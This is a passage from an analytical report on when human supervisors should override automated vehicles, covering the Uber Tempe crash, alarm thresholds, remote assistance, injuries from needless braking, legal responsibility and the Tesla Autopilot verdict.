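| Automatic slowdown or stop | The software | A slower car is a safer one | Needless stops, some in bad places |

### A standing instruction

"Intervene when in doubt" is easy to remember, but it covers both easing off five seconds before a possible crash, which reduces crashes in the running example, and grabbing the wheel in the last second, which increases them. It also doesn't help a supervisor who feels no doubt.

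Uber gave its test operators almost the opposite instruction in 2018. According to the NTSB, Uber expected them to step in only when circumstances were "truly collision-imminent", not merely because the system had made an error or misclassified an object. Operators also had to watch the road and the system, hold their hands above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake, and record unusual events on a tablet.

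Hovering over the controls shortens reaction time, but the rule of waiting until a collision is imminent can use up more time than hovering saves. In Tempe, the operator had to decide 2.6 to 3.6 seconds before impact. Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second would then have been 3.6 to 5 metres from the point of impact, or at least the width of a typical lane. To judge a collision imminent at that distance, the operator would have had to predict that the woman would keep walking.

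Uber's software also relied on the operator to act while it suppressed emergency braking, but the operator's own instructions were to wait.

The crash is a poor test of the instruction, because the operator was not watching the road and better wording would not have helped. Her phone account was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. Uber also caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones between April 2017 and February 2018, although it seldom checked the videos from inside its cars.

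After the crash, Uber put a second person in each car and installed a camera system. The system sounds a chime when the person in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds, and it reports the lapse to a manager. A standing instruction works only if the supervisor is paying attention, and these measures enforce that attention.

### Signs a supervisor can look for

Supervisors need less judgement when they have a list of observable triggers to act on. One trigger might be an object whose label changes three times in two seconds. In Tempe, this trigger would have fired about 3.8 seconds before impact, just early enough even for a driver who needed 2.5 seconds to react, if a display or sound had alerted them at once. Uber's operators could not see the labels, and they were not supposed to act on misclassifications.

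Designing a trigger that fits a past crash is easy. Nobody has published how often labels changed three times in two seconds on Uber's uneventful trips, and such changes could have been common if distant objects often changed label as the car approached. Better evidence comes from the simulated city drives that Liang and colleagues studied, in which frequent changes of plan were a warning sign. But a supervisor who relied on this sign alone would still often override unnecessarily and often fail to override when needed.

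Triggers that depend on the software changing its label or plan fail when the system is consistently wrong. For example, a car may hold its speed towards a row of cones without changing either. A good list of triggers therefore also needs signs that do not depend on the software, such as the car not having begun to slow by the point where a careful driver would have.

A display of the system's uncertainty could also prompt the supervisor to take over, but recent driving experiments offer only indirect evidence on whether it would. The displays that Wang and colleagues tested had no significant direct effect on takeovers, but those displays did not include confidence scores. Zhang and colleagues told people how accurate the car's suggestions were in general, but did not test a live score that falls as a hazard approaches.

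A live confidence score may not help much in an emergency, because confidence in the stop-sign simulations could change too fast for a person to follow. If the system failed while the screen still showed 95%, the display would only reassure the supervisor. An uncertainty display seems more promising for slow changes, such as thickening fog, when the driver has time to slow down.

### Where to set the alarm

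With an alarm, the designer decides in advance how much evidence is enough. The alarm should sound when the chance of failure, given the monitor's score, is above the override threshold p*. Rearranging the formula for the meaning of an alarm gives this condition:

P(score | failure) / P(score | safe) > [p* / (1 − p*)] × [(1 − b) / b]

The left side is how many times more common the score is before failures than in safe driving, and b is the base rate of failure. If b is 1 in 1,000, this ratio must be above about 3.6 in the early case and about 507 in the late one. The designer has to use the threshold for when the supervisor will act, which is later than when the alarm sounds. If an alarm sounds four seconds before a crash and the supervisor takes two seconds to respond, the designer has to use the higher threshold that applies with two seconds left.

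This condition assumes that the supervisor responds to every alarm. The table compares the alarm from the running example with a stricter one, using the early case's values for h1, h0 and the fixed cost. The stricter alarm's catch rate and false-alarm rate are invented.

| | Sensitive alarm | Strict alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Failures caught | 90% | 60% |
| False alarms in safe ten-second windows | 5% | 0.5% |
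| Alarms per hour | 18 | 2 |
| Expected harm per 100,000 windows if the supervisor always responds, in crashes | 49 | 59 |
| Expected harm if the supervisor responds half the time | 75 | 80 |

With no alarm, the expected harm would be 100 crashes. The sensitive alarm is better if the supervisor responds to both alarms equally often, but a person who hears 18 alarms an hour, nearly all false, is unlikely to respond as reliably as one who hears two. If the supervisor always responds to the strict alarm, they would have to respond to the sensitive one more than about 81% of the time for it to be better.

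Cheng and colleagues found the same trade-off between false alarms and missed collisions when they set a stricter threshold for their Apollo monitor. They did not test how drivers would respond after a week of such alarms, which a designer would need to know to choose between the two settings.

Good alarms create a different problem because people come to rely on their silence, as Inagaki (2011) describes in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour*. If an alert has preceded almost every hazard so far, a driver may conclude that no alert means no hazard. The sensitive alarm misses 10 of every 100 failures, and a supervisor who has stopped looking will miss them too.

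### Slowing down before asking

The car can also reduce the danger first and consult the person afterwards. Koopman (2026), in *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance*, sets out a sequence for remote help with "edge cases", by which he means anything that the system's training did not cover well enough, however ordinary it looks to a person:

1. The system detects the unusual case and reduces the risk.
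2. It calls for help over a reliable connection.
3. A skilled assistant is available, with urgent calls taking priority.
4. The assistant gains an understanding of the scene.
5. The assistant has the authority to act, or passes the decision to someone who does.

The order matters because a person takes so long to understand the situation. Koopman accepts that ten seconds may be enough for a prepared driver to take over on an empty highway, but suggests that a person might need 45 seconds or a minute when the situation ahead is chaotic. He gives no data for those figures. If 45 seconds is about right, a car that kept going at 50 km/h would travel 625 metres before the assistant was ready. Waymo compares the speed of its connection to the blink of an eye, so nearly all the delay comes from the person, and a faster data link would not shorten it much.

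If each of the five steps works 98% of the time, independently of the others, the whole sequence works about 90% of the time. Detection is probably the weakest step, since a system with high confidence in a wrong answer neither slows down nor calls for help. The connection may also fail, so Koopman wants the vehicle to stay safe during a communications blackout, which means it must be able to reach a minimal risk condition on its own.

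The supply of assistants limits how cautious the system can be. Suppose a company's 3,000 cars each ask for help once every two hours, and each request occupies an assistant for one minute. On average, 25 assistants are busy. If a more cautious setting tripled the number of requests, the company would need 75, slightly more than the 70 or so that Waymo had on duty for a fleet of about that size. A power cut could cause a much larger surge. Koopman warns against pressing engineers to reduce the number of requests, since the easiest way to do so is to let the car carry on when it should ask for help.

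All five steps can work and still produce a bad decision. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, a robotaxi's software prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether the car was facing a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past a stopped bus that had its red lights on and its stop signs out. Three human drivers also passed the bus. Because a mistaken "no" could have killed a child and a mistaken "yes" would have caused only a short delay, a company might reasonably accept a "yes" from one assistant but require two to agree on a "no".

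MITRE (2025), an American non-profit research organisation, recommends that companies develop, test and operate remote assistance as a safety-critical function until there is enough evidence that it does not introduce risks.

There is some evidence that slowing or braking automatically can work. In simulations by Chahine and colleagues, full braking at the alarm avoided nearly all the collisions they retested. Uber removed its one-second braking delay after the Tempe crash and reported no increase in hard braking for hazards that did not exist. But by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, where a car needs to brake for fewer distant and uncertain objects. Uber also simulated the crash with newer software, which predicted the woman's path and began to brake more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. However, the simulation was Uber's own and included several software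 changes besides the removal of the delay.

An opinion article in Streetsblog proposes that US federal standards should require manufacturers to demonstrate what a vehicle does when its confidence drops, when it slows or stops, and who may override it. The standards would also define the powers of remote helpers and require companies to log how the helpers use those powers. Such a test would be more informative than a crash rate about how a car handles rare situations, but the manufacturer would still have to think of the situations to test.

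### What needless stops cost

Stopping can injure people even if nothing hits the car. *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* (Richman, 2026) reported in September that sudden braking and unpredictable manoeuvres had injured test drivers at Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, and that some had needed months off work. The reports are based on a review of US workplace safety data by the news site TechCrunch, which included more than 20 injuries, according to Gizmodo's *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers*.

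According to BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*, Transdev, which employs test drivers for Waymo, reported 11 injuries in three cities in 2025, mostly from aggressive braking. One driver in Phoenix was off work for more than 150 days after an unexplained braking event. Zoox drivers described abrupt braking for nonexistent road debris and sudden stops when an internal fault shut down the automated system. Zoox replied that hard braking is sometimes necessary and that the injuries were few compared with the millions of miles its fleet had driven.

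Both points are fair, but to set a threshold, a designer needs to know what share of hard stops cause an injury and what share are needless, rather than the number of injuries per mile. The injury reports cannot show either share, because they leave out the stops that hurt nobody.

The running example assumes that each override does a fixed harm equal to 0.0005 of the harm of a crash. If one hard stop in 100 caused an injury a twentieth as bad as a crash, those injuries alone would account for all of that fixed harm (0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005). The fixed harm would have to be about 40 times as high, at 0.02, to raise the early threshold to 3.1% and reverse the advice to act on the 1.8% alarm. But at one injury per 100 hard stops, a car that braked hard at all 18 alarms an hour would injure someone about every five and a half hours. No company could run a service like that, so weak evidence can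 justify easing off, but hard braking needs much stronger evidence.

A stopped car that blocks the road also causes problems for people outside it. Streetsblog notes that NHTSA warned in July of a pattern of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other first responders. A few needless stops a day across a fleet may be tolerable on wide streets but dangerous outside a fire station.

### Who should have the final say?

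Someone still has to decide what happens when the person and the software disagree. Inagaki, a risk engineer, distinguishes two designs for systems that correct a driver's mistakes. The driver can override the system's action under "soft protection" but not under "hard protection". He notes that drivers sometimes prefer soft protection, even though it may not prevent every error.

Inagaki argues that a system may sometimes need to take control without the driver's permission, because the driver may be distracted or have too little time to respond to a warning. The best reason to let the driver override the system is that it may have assessed the situation incorrectly. But emergency braking lasts only a few seconds, and Inagaki thinks it is unrealistic to expect a driver to judge the system's performance and correct it in that time. Soft protection, which lets the driver override the system,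 is therefore much more useful during a gradual slowdown than during an emergency stop.

Waymo's remote assistance resembles hard protection, because the software can reject an assistant's advice. This may stop some bad advice, such as driving into an obstacle that the sensors clearly detect. It offers less protection when the software has sent the assistant a question because it cannot resolve the question itself. Koopman makes this point about the school bus case, where the software's ability to reject bad advice did not prevent the mistake.

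The case for giving people the final say is partly moral. Söffker and Shyshova (2025), in *Reliability or ethics*, summarise the usual reasons, which are that only people can bear moral responsibility, weigh conflicting values and adapt to situations nobody programmed for, and that people want to keep control over matters of life and death. Against this, they point out that software is fast, consistent and never tired, and that people choose its goals, training data and rules. On this view, an automatic decision is still partly a human one, made months earlier by designers with time to think, although those designers could not see the scene in front of the car.

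The two engineers also present results from an experiment in which people had a few seconds to recognise objects in road traffic. Some worked alone. In an "AI-first" version, software marked the objects and the person had the final say. In a "human-first" version, the person answered and the software prompted a second look if its answer differed. The table shows the share of errors.

| Time limit | Person alone | AI-first | Human-first |
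|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 20% | not tested | not tested |
| 6 seconds | 15% | 22% | 32% |
| 8 seconds | 15% | 19% | 28% |
| 10 seconds | 38% | 18% | 30% |

Söffker and Shyshova report an error rate of 11.3% for the software alone and conclude that it outperformed every arrangement involving a person. If they are right, the morally preferred decision-maker is less reliable than the software.

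The 11.3% and the human error rates measure different things, which weakens the comparison. The 11.3% is 100% minus the software's mean average precision, a score for how well a detector finds and labels objects across a range of confidence levels, not the share of its answers that were wrong. The paper's summary table also appears to swap the AI-first and human-first error rates, because the paper's other two tables agree with each other and contradict it.

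The corrections are more relevant to overriding. In the AI-first version, 882 results came from people's corrections, and 496 of these (56%) were right. In the human-first version, 743 came from the software's corrections, and only 169 of these (23%) were right. Disagreements probably arose mostly over difficult images, so neither figure measures overall ability. But the figures suggest that software with a good average score can be a poor guide when a person disagrees with it. However, the task was to recognise objects, not to control a car.

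A company could divide authority differently for different decisions. For example, it could let either the person or the software stop the car, but require both to agree before it moves again. Suppose each would let the car go 2% of the time when it should wait, and hold it back 5% of the time when it should go, independently of the other. Requiring agreement would reduce wrongful starts to 0.04% but increase needless waits to nearly 10%. That would be worthwhile beside a school bus but not on a level crossing, where waiting needlessly may be more dangerous than starting wrongly.

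## Who is responsible when an override goes wrong or never comes?

When a person and the software can each stop a car, either can fail to, and a crash may be blamed on both, as well as on the company that paired them. Responsibility for the crash can be causal, moral or legal. A person is causally responsible if the crash would not have happened without their action or inaction. They are morally responsible if they deserve blame, which normally requires that they could have known about the danger and acted differently. They are legally responsible if the law imposes a consequence on them for the crash, such as a duty to pay compensation or a criminal sentence. Some laws make a car's owner pay for a crash that nobody could have prevented, so a person can be legally responsible without deserving any blame.

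### What the supervisor caused

Failing to override causes a crash only if an override would have prevented it. In the running example, an early override prevents 70% of crashes and a late one prevents 10%. So when a supervisor freezes in the last second, nine in ten of the crashes that follow would have happened even with a late override.

A crash after an override is just as ambiguous. In the late case, overrides cause about 75% of the crashes that follow them if an alarm means a 1.8% chance of a crash, but only about 18% if it means a 20% chance. The crashes could look identical from outside, so to tell them apart investigators have to reconstruct what the system would have done without the override, using data that the company controls. Smith and Wansley note in *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026) that companies generally decide which driving data to keep, and may do so strategically where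 no law specifies what they must keep.

### Who was responsible in Tempe?

The NTSB investigates crashes to prevent more of them, not to decide who is guilty. It found that the probable cause of the Tempe crash was the operator's failure to watch the road and the automated driving system because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. It also found that Uber contributed by assessing risks inadequately, supervising its operators ineffectively and doing too little about their tendency to grow complacent, all of which the board traced to a poor safety culture. Other contributing factors were that the pedestrian crossed outside a crosswalk, possibly with her judgement impaired by drugs, and that Arizona's transport department did not oversee testing closely enough.

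Deciding which factor caused the death and which only contributed is partly a matter of judgement. Volvo's own emergency braking would probably have prevented the death if Uber had not switched it off, so Uber's decision to disable it meets the same "but for" test as the operator's inattention. The board addressed all six of its recommendations to organisations: Uber, Arizona, the federal regulator and the association of state motor vehicle administrators.

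In the criminal case, however, prosecutors declined to charge Uber and charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*. The conviction could become a misdemeanour if she completed the probation. The prosecutor told the court that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. Her lawyer replied that Uber had removed the second employee who might have helped, and that a crash had been only a matter of time.

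The two sides also disagreed about what Vasquez was looking at. The authorities said she was watching a television show. Her lawyers said the show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a messaging program for Uber staff on her work phone. If her lawyers were right, Uber shares some of the blame for the distraction, though she was still looking away from the road. The case ended in a plea, so no jury decided which account was right.

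### Crumple zones and gaps

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, a human operator can take the blame when a system they barely controlled fails, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009.

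Tempe is an imperfect example of Elish's idea because the operator had control, and probably enough time to use it if she had been watching. She was paid to watch the road and didn't, so it seems fairest to say that she deserved blame but bore more than her share, since she alone faced prosecution. Elish's idea fits better when a supervisor is alert and a silent failure leaves almost no time to react. Even the practised drivers in Wang and colleagues' simulator missed some silent failures.

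In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias described the opposite problem, which he called the "responsibility gap". Neither the makers nor the users of a machine that learns can predict what it will do in every situation. If blame requires knowledge and control, there may be harms for which nobody deserves blame, even though it seems that somebody should.

Critics answer that a company can deserve blame for releasing a product even if it did not foresee the particular error. Uber could not have predicted how its software would label one woman with a bicycle, but it could have known that the software never assigned pedestrians outside a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road, because its own engineers had designed it that way. Others think the responsibility gap matters less than Matthias feared, because the law can make a company pay without finding anyone at fault. Compensation helps the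 injured, but it may not satisfy a bereaved family that wants somebody to answer for the death, and a rich company may treat the payments as a running cost.

A company that fears a responsibility gap, in which no one can fairly be held responsible for a crash, can make a supervisor responsible. If that person has no real chance of preventing the crash but is blamed for it anyway, they become a moral crumple zone.

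### Meaningful human control

Some philosophers and engineers want to prevent both problems by designing systems for "meaningful human control". *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (Suryana, 2026) divides this standard into two conditions. "Tracking" means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons. "Tracing" means that responsibility for the outcome leads back to a person who was able to understand the system and their own role in it. Uber's test car failed the tracking condition because it did not respond to an obvious reason to slow down. It is less clear whether it met the tracing condition, because the operator had the power to act but managers knew more about the software's weaknesses.

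Tracking does not require a human to be driving. It can even count against an override if the system is responding to good reasons and the supervisor is panicking. But it is hard to say whose reasons count. *A Human Reasons-based Supervision Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) includes those of drivers, vulnerable road users and policymakers. Suppose a car is stuck behind a slow cyclist on an empty road where the law forbids crossing the centre line. The passenger wants to get past, the cyclist wants plenty of room and the lawmaker wants drivers to obey the line. No manoeuvre satisfies all three. The researchers' software detects when the planned path conflicts with such reasons and prompts the car to plan again, but they have tested it only in simulation. Someone must still decide how much weight to give each reason.

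Tracing is hard to check. Suryana found that recorded driving behaviour could reveal some aspects of tracking but not whether the tracing condition held. A person's hands may be near the wheel while they have no idea that the system is about to fail. A company could also claim to satisfy the condition by naming a responsible person, which is how a moral crumple zone arises, so that person must be able to understand and act in practice, not just according to their job description.

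One of the propositions that Suryana offered for debate with the dissertation is that operators will keep feeling responsible only if they continuously perceive the situation as potentially hazardous. Good engineering works against this, because a system that almost never fails gives operators little reason to perceive a hazard.

### Whom do people blame?

*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) tested how people divide blame between a human and a machine. In the main experiment, 786 Americans read about a car with a main driver and a second driver whose job was to correct the main driver's mistakes. In the "missed intervention" story, the main driver stayed on course towards a pedestrian, the second driver did nothing, and the pedestrian died. In the "bad intervention" story, the main driver was on a safe course, and the second driver steered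 into a pedestrian in another lane. Readers rated, from 0 to 100, how blameworthy each driver was and how far each had caused the death. The two ratings did not differ significantly, so the researchers combined them.

| Who drives and who supervises | Missed: human | Missed: machine | Bad: human | Bad: machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine drives, human supervises | 73 | 57 | 87 | 16 |
| Human drives, machine supervises | 78 | 53 | 19 | 84 |

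After a bad intervention, readers mostly blamed the driver who had intervened, with no significant difference between a person and a machine. After a missed intervention, both drivers had made a mistake, and readers blamed the machine less than the human in either role. When both drivers were machines, each received a blame rating of about 68. When a person replaced the supervising machine, the other machine's rating fell to 57, although it had done exactly the same thing. This is fairly direct evidence for Elish's idea, since having a human supervisor reduced the blame on the machine.

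A second experiment gave a similar result. A fully automated car that hit the pedestrian scored 76, and one with a human supervisor scored about 60. Readers rated the two as equally competent, so perceived competence does not explain the difference, and the researchers leave the reason open. The difference disappeared in a third experiment, in which the drivers had to choose between killing one pedestrian and killing five.

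The experiments used written stories, which participants read online in 2017, and the stories left no doubt that both drivers had made a mistake. A real supervisor may have had one second to react and no warning, and the experiments do not show how far people would excuse a mistake made under those conditions.

### What the law says about silence and warnings

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle travels autonomously only if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it in order to intervene immediately. The person in the driving seat is then a "user-in-charge", with immunity from prosecution for how the car drives itself. A company, the "authorised self-driving entity", is responsible for that instead. If the car issues a "transition demand", the user must take over, and the immunity ends when the time allowed runs out. Vehicles with no user-in-charge need a licensed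 operator to oversee them. The government has aimed to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027. Safety drivers in London monitor the road in order to intervene, so they remain drivers in the ordinary sense.

Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving created the role of "technical supervisor", a person who can remotely switch off a driverless vehicle and approve manoeuvres that it proposes. The supervisor does not have to watch continuously but must respond when the vehicle signals a problem. If an approved manoeuvre would endanger people, the vehicle must not carry it out and must stop safely instead. The vehicle's registered keeper must compensate injured people even without proof of fault, and must carry insurance that also covers the supervisor.

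When an automated driving system fails without warning, neither the British user-in-charge nor the German technical supervisor has clearly failed in a duty, and the claim falls on a company, a keeper or an insurer. The driver of a Level 2 car has no such protection anywhere, because that driver must keep watch whether or not the car gives a warning.

The United States has no national equivalent. When Smith and Wansley wrote in early 2026, the country had no federal statute specific to automated driving. NHTSA relied on crash reports, investigations and recalls, and had not set performance rules for driving software. In 2025 it stopped requiring reports of some crashes with less than $1,000 of property damage, so low-speed mistakes by remote operators could go unreported.

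State law assigns some of the responsibility to companies. Arizona's statute lets the authorities issue a traffic citation to the company that operates a driverless car. California had no explicit way to ticket a car with nobody in it until a 2024 law allowed the police to send the company a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". California also requires companies to prove they could pay a $5 million judgment, and it can withdraw their permits. It suspended Cruise's in 2023, partly because the company had told officials about the collision with a pedestrian but not that its car had then dragged her. Cruise also paid a $1.5 million federal fine. As Smith and Wansley describe them, neither state's rules settle whether a remote assistant who gave bad advice was negligent.

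### Verdicts on partly automated cars

American courts usually consider the driver's responsibility first. In December 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, ran a red light in California and killed two people. Prosecutors charged the driver with vehicular manslaughter in 2022, which LAist describes as probably the first felony case of its kind.

The most important civil case arose from a crash in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. George McGee was using Tesla's Autopilot when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. His car went through an intersection at about 62 mph (100 km/h) and hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a federal jury found Tesla 33% responsible, as Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash*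 reports. The jury ordered Tesla to pay $42.6 million in compensatory damages and $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla maintained that McGee, who had already settled, was entirely to blame.

Part of the dispute was about what Tesla had led drivers to believe. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* quotes a 2016 promotional video in which Tesla said that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons". The footage later turned out to be staged. A company that tells people this has weak grounds for expecting their full attention. Still, McGee was an adult who knew he had taken his eyes off the road.

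Judge Beth Bloom refused in February 2026 to set the verdict aside, holding that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla appealed. A supporting brief argued that there was no basis for punishing the company when the jury had held the driver primarily responsible, according to Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026). That argument is incomplete by itself because punitive damages depend on how badly the company behaved, not on its share of the fault, which determines who compensates the victims. A company can behave very badly while causing a third of the harm. The foundation also denies that Tesla's conduct was reprehensible, which is the stronger argument if the appeal court accepts it.

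The victims' side replied in September that the jury had heard enough to conclude that Tesla misled McGee and that defects in the car contributed to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). On 9 November, Tesla was still asking the court to throw out the verdict, arguing that McGee's recklessness caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

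Awad and colleagues had predicted that juries would be lenient toward manufacturers when both the human and the machine made a mistake. The Florida jury did assign two-thirds of the fault to the human, but it also ordered the manufacturer to pay punitive damages nearly five times as large as the compensation. The experiments' scenarios contained no misleading advertisements, which may explain why the jury was harsher than they predicted.

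There are few other verdicts to compare. Tesla had settled at least four more Autopilot lawsuits by February 2026, and in September it settled one over a 2023 crash into a parked fire truck (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*). A Florida bill to limit manufacturers' liability for such systems died in committee in March, according to Electrek.

### The dispute over remote assistants

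When nobody is in the car, the argument about responsibility shifts to the people who advise it remotely. In February 2026 Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven American companies how they use such people, and his office based *Remote Back Seat Operators* on their replies. All seven refused to say how often their cars need help, and all seven said their software would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox, for example, wrote that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk".

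In *Waymo's Remote Assistance Isn't Scandalous*, Miller (2026) gives a reasonable argument for the companies' position. Suppose a car slows or stops because traffic cones have fallen over and it cannot tell which lane is open. A remote assistant replies that the left lane is clear. The software checks this against its sensor data and, if the two don't match, can request help again or keep the car where it is. Miller likens the assistant to an air traffic controller, and the request to a taxi driver radioing a dispatcher. On this view, the software remains responsible because it controls the car and can reject the advice. Miller also thinks a car that requests help is better designed than one that guesses.

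Koopman objects to the conclusion that the assistant has no safety role. He argues that any advice that affects how the vehicle moves can hurt someone, Yoshida reports in *Remote Operators and Their Accountability*. Koopman also finds it odd that companies deny the role but, when asked about their assistants' qualifications, stress their safety records and how closely they are monitored. He suspects that admitting the role would bring regulation.

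The comparison with air traffic control supports Koopman's position more than the companies'. Controllers do not fly aircraft, and pilots may refuse their instructions, but a controller's mistake can still affect safety. The software's ability to refuse an instruction shows only that it acted last. Markey's office cites the school bus incident in Austin as a reason to doubt the companies' assurance.

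The label affects what an injured person has to prove. If an assistant owes a duty of care, the injured person can argue in an ordinary negligence claim that the assistant's answer was careless. If the law considers only the software, they may have to prove that the product was defective. Koopman says this is much more expensive and harder to win, and there may be no defect if the software handled a wrong answer as its designers intended. An obvious solution is to leave the software in charge of the driving but hold the company responsible for both the software's mistakes and the assistant's, since it chose the software and the people who advise it.

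Other findings in Markey's investigation relate less directly to accountability. Half of Waymo's assistants work overseas and need only a local driving licence. Their average one-way delay is 250 milliseconds, compared with 150 for assistants in the United States. The extra 100 milliseconds hardly matters for a stationary car. Markey's office cites research that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but accepts that nobody has established a limit for remote advice. It also did not show that overseas assistants make more mistakes. Miller, who defends remote assistance in general, agrees that working across borders makes accountability and oversight harder.

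The companies' refusal to disclose how often assistants intervene may matter most. Smith and Wansley note that one company's robotaxis needed help every four to five miles in late 2023. Without current figures, outsiders can't tell how rare the Austin mistake was.

### How blame changes the decision

A supervisor who expects blame may not choose the act with the lowest expected harm. Let M be the blame for a crash after doing nothing, D the blame for a crash that an override causes, and R the blame for a failed rescue. A supervisor who cared only about avoiding blame would override when:

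p > h0·D / (M − h1·R + h0·D)

This holds as long as the denominator is positive. If it is zero or negative, the supervisor would never override. For a supervisor blamed only for failing to act, D and R are zero, so the threshold is zero and every alarm justifies taking the wheel. A supervisor blamed only for acting has M equal to zero and should never override.

Real blame falls on both. Awad and colleagues' ratings for a human supervisor suggest an M of 73 and a D of 87. Their study did not test failed rescues, so the table uses three assumptions about R.

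| Blame for a failed rescue | Early threshold | Late threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None, because the supervisor tried | 0.2% | 5.6% |
| As much as for doing nothing | 0.3% | 37% |
| As much as for causing a crash | 0.4% | Never override |

The thresholds for minimising harm were 0.4% early on and 34% in the last second. Blame therefore makes little difference early on, when an override usually works. In the last second, how others judge a failed rescue matters a great deal. If they forgive the attempt, a supervisor has reason to grab the wheel at a 10% chance of a crash, which would cause more crashes than it prevented. If they cannot tell a failed rescue from a crash the supervisor caused, and blame both equally, the supervisor best protects their reputation by doing nothing, even when a crash is certain. Good records of what the system was about to do would help prevent both errors.

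Small penalties can distort the early decision too. Most early alarms are false, so a company that penalizes supervisors for each needless slowdown will penalize them often. Under the middle row's assumption about R, a penalty only about 1% as severe as the blame for a missed crash would be enough to stop a self-protective supervisor from slowing down at the 1.8% alarm.

The law can also discourage intervention. A British user-in-charge who sees a hazard but receives no transition demand keeps their immunity by waiting. If they take the wheel, they become the driver again, with a driver's liability. Their own safety is still a strong reason to act, but a remote supervisor lacks that incentive.

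Nobody appears to have measured whether supervisors change their decisions to avoid blame. Awad and colleagues raise the possibility that drivers will learn to leave a machine's wrong intervention uncorrected so that the machine takes the blame. Their ratings suggest this could work for a driver whose car intervenes by itself, since that driver received only 19 points after a bad intervention. It would work badly for a human supervisor, who received 73 points for doing nothing.

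An employer could remove much of the distortion by paying for crashes caused by either missed or bad overrides and protecting supervisors who follow its instructions in good faith. It would then have a financial reason to set the override threshold near the level that minimises harm. Supervisors could still be prosecuted, as the Tempe case shows, and drivers of privately owned cars have no employer to share the risk.
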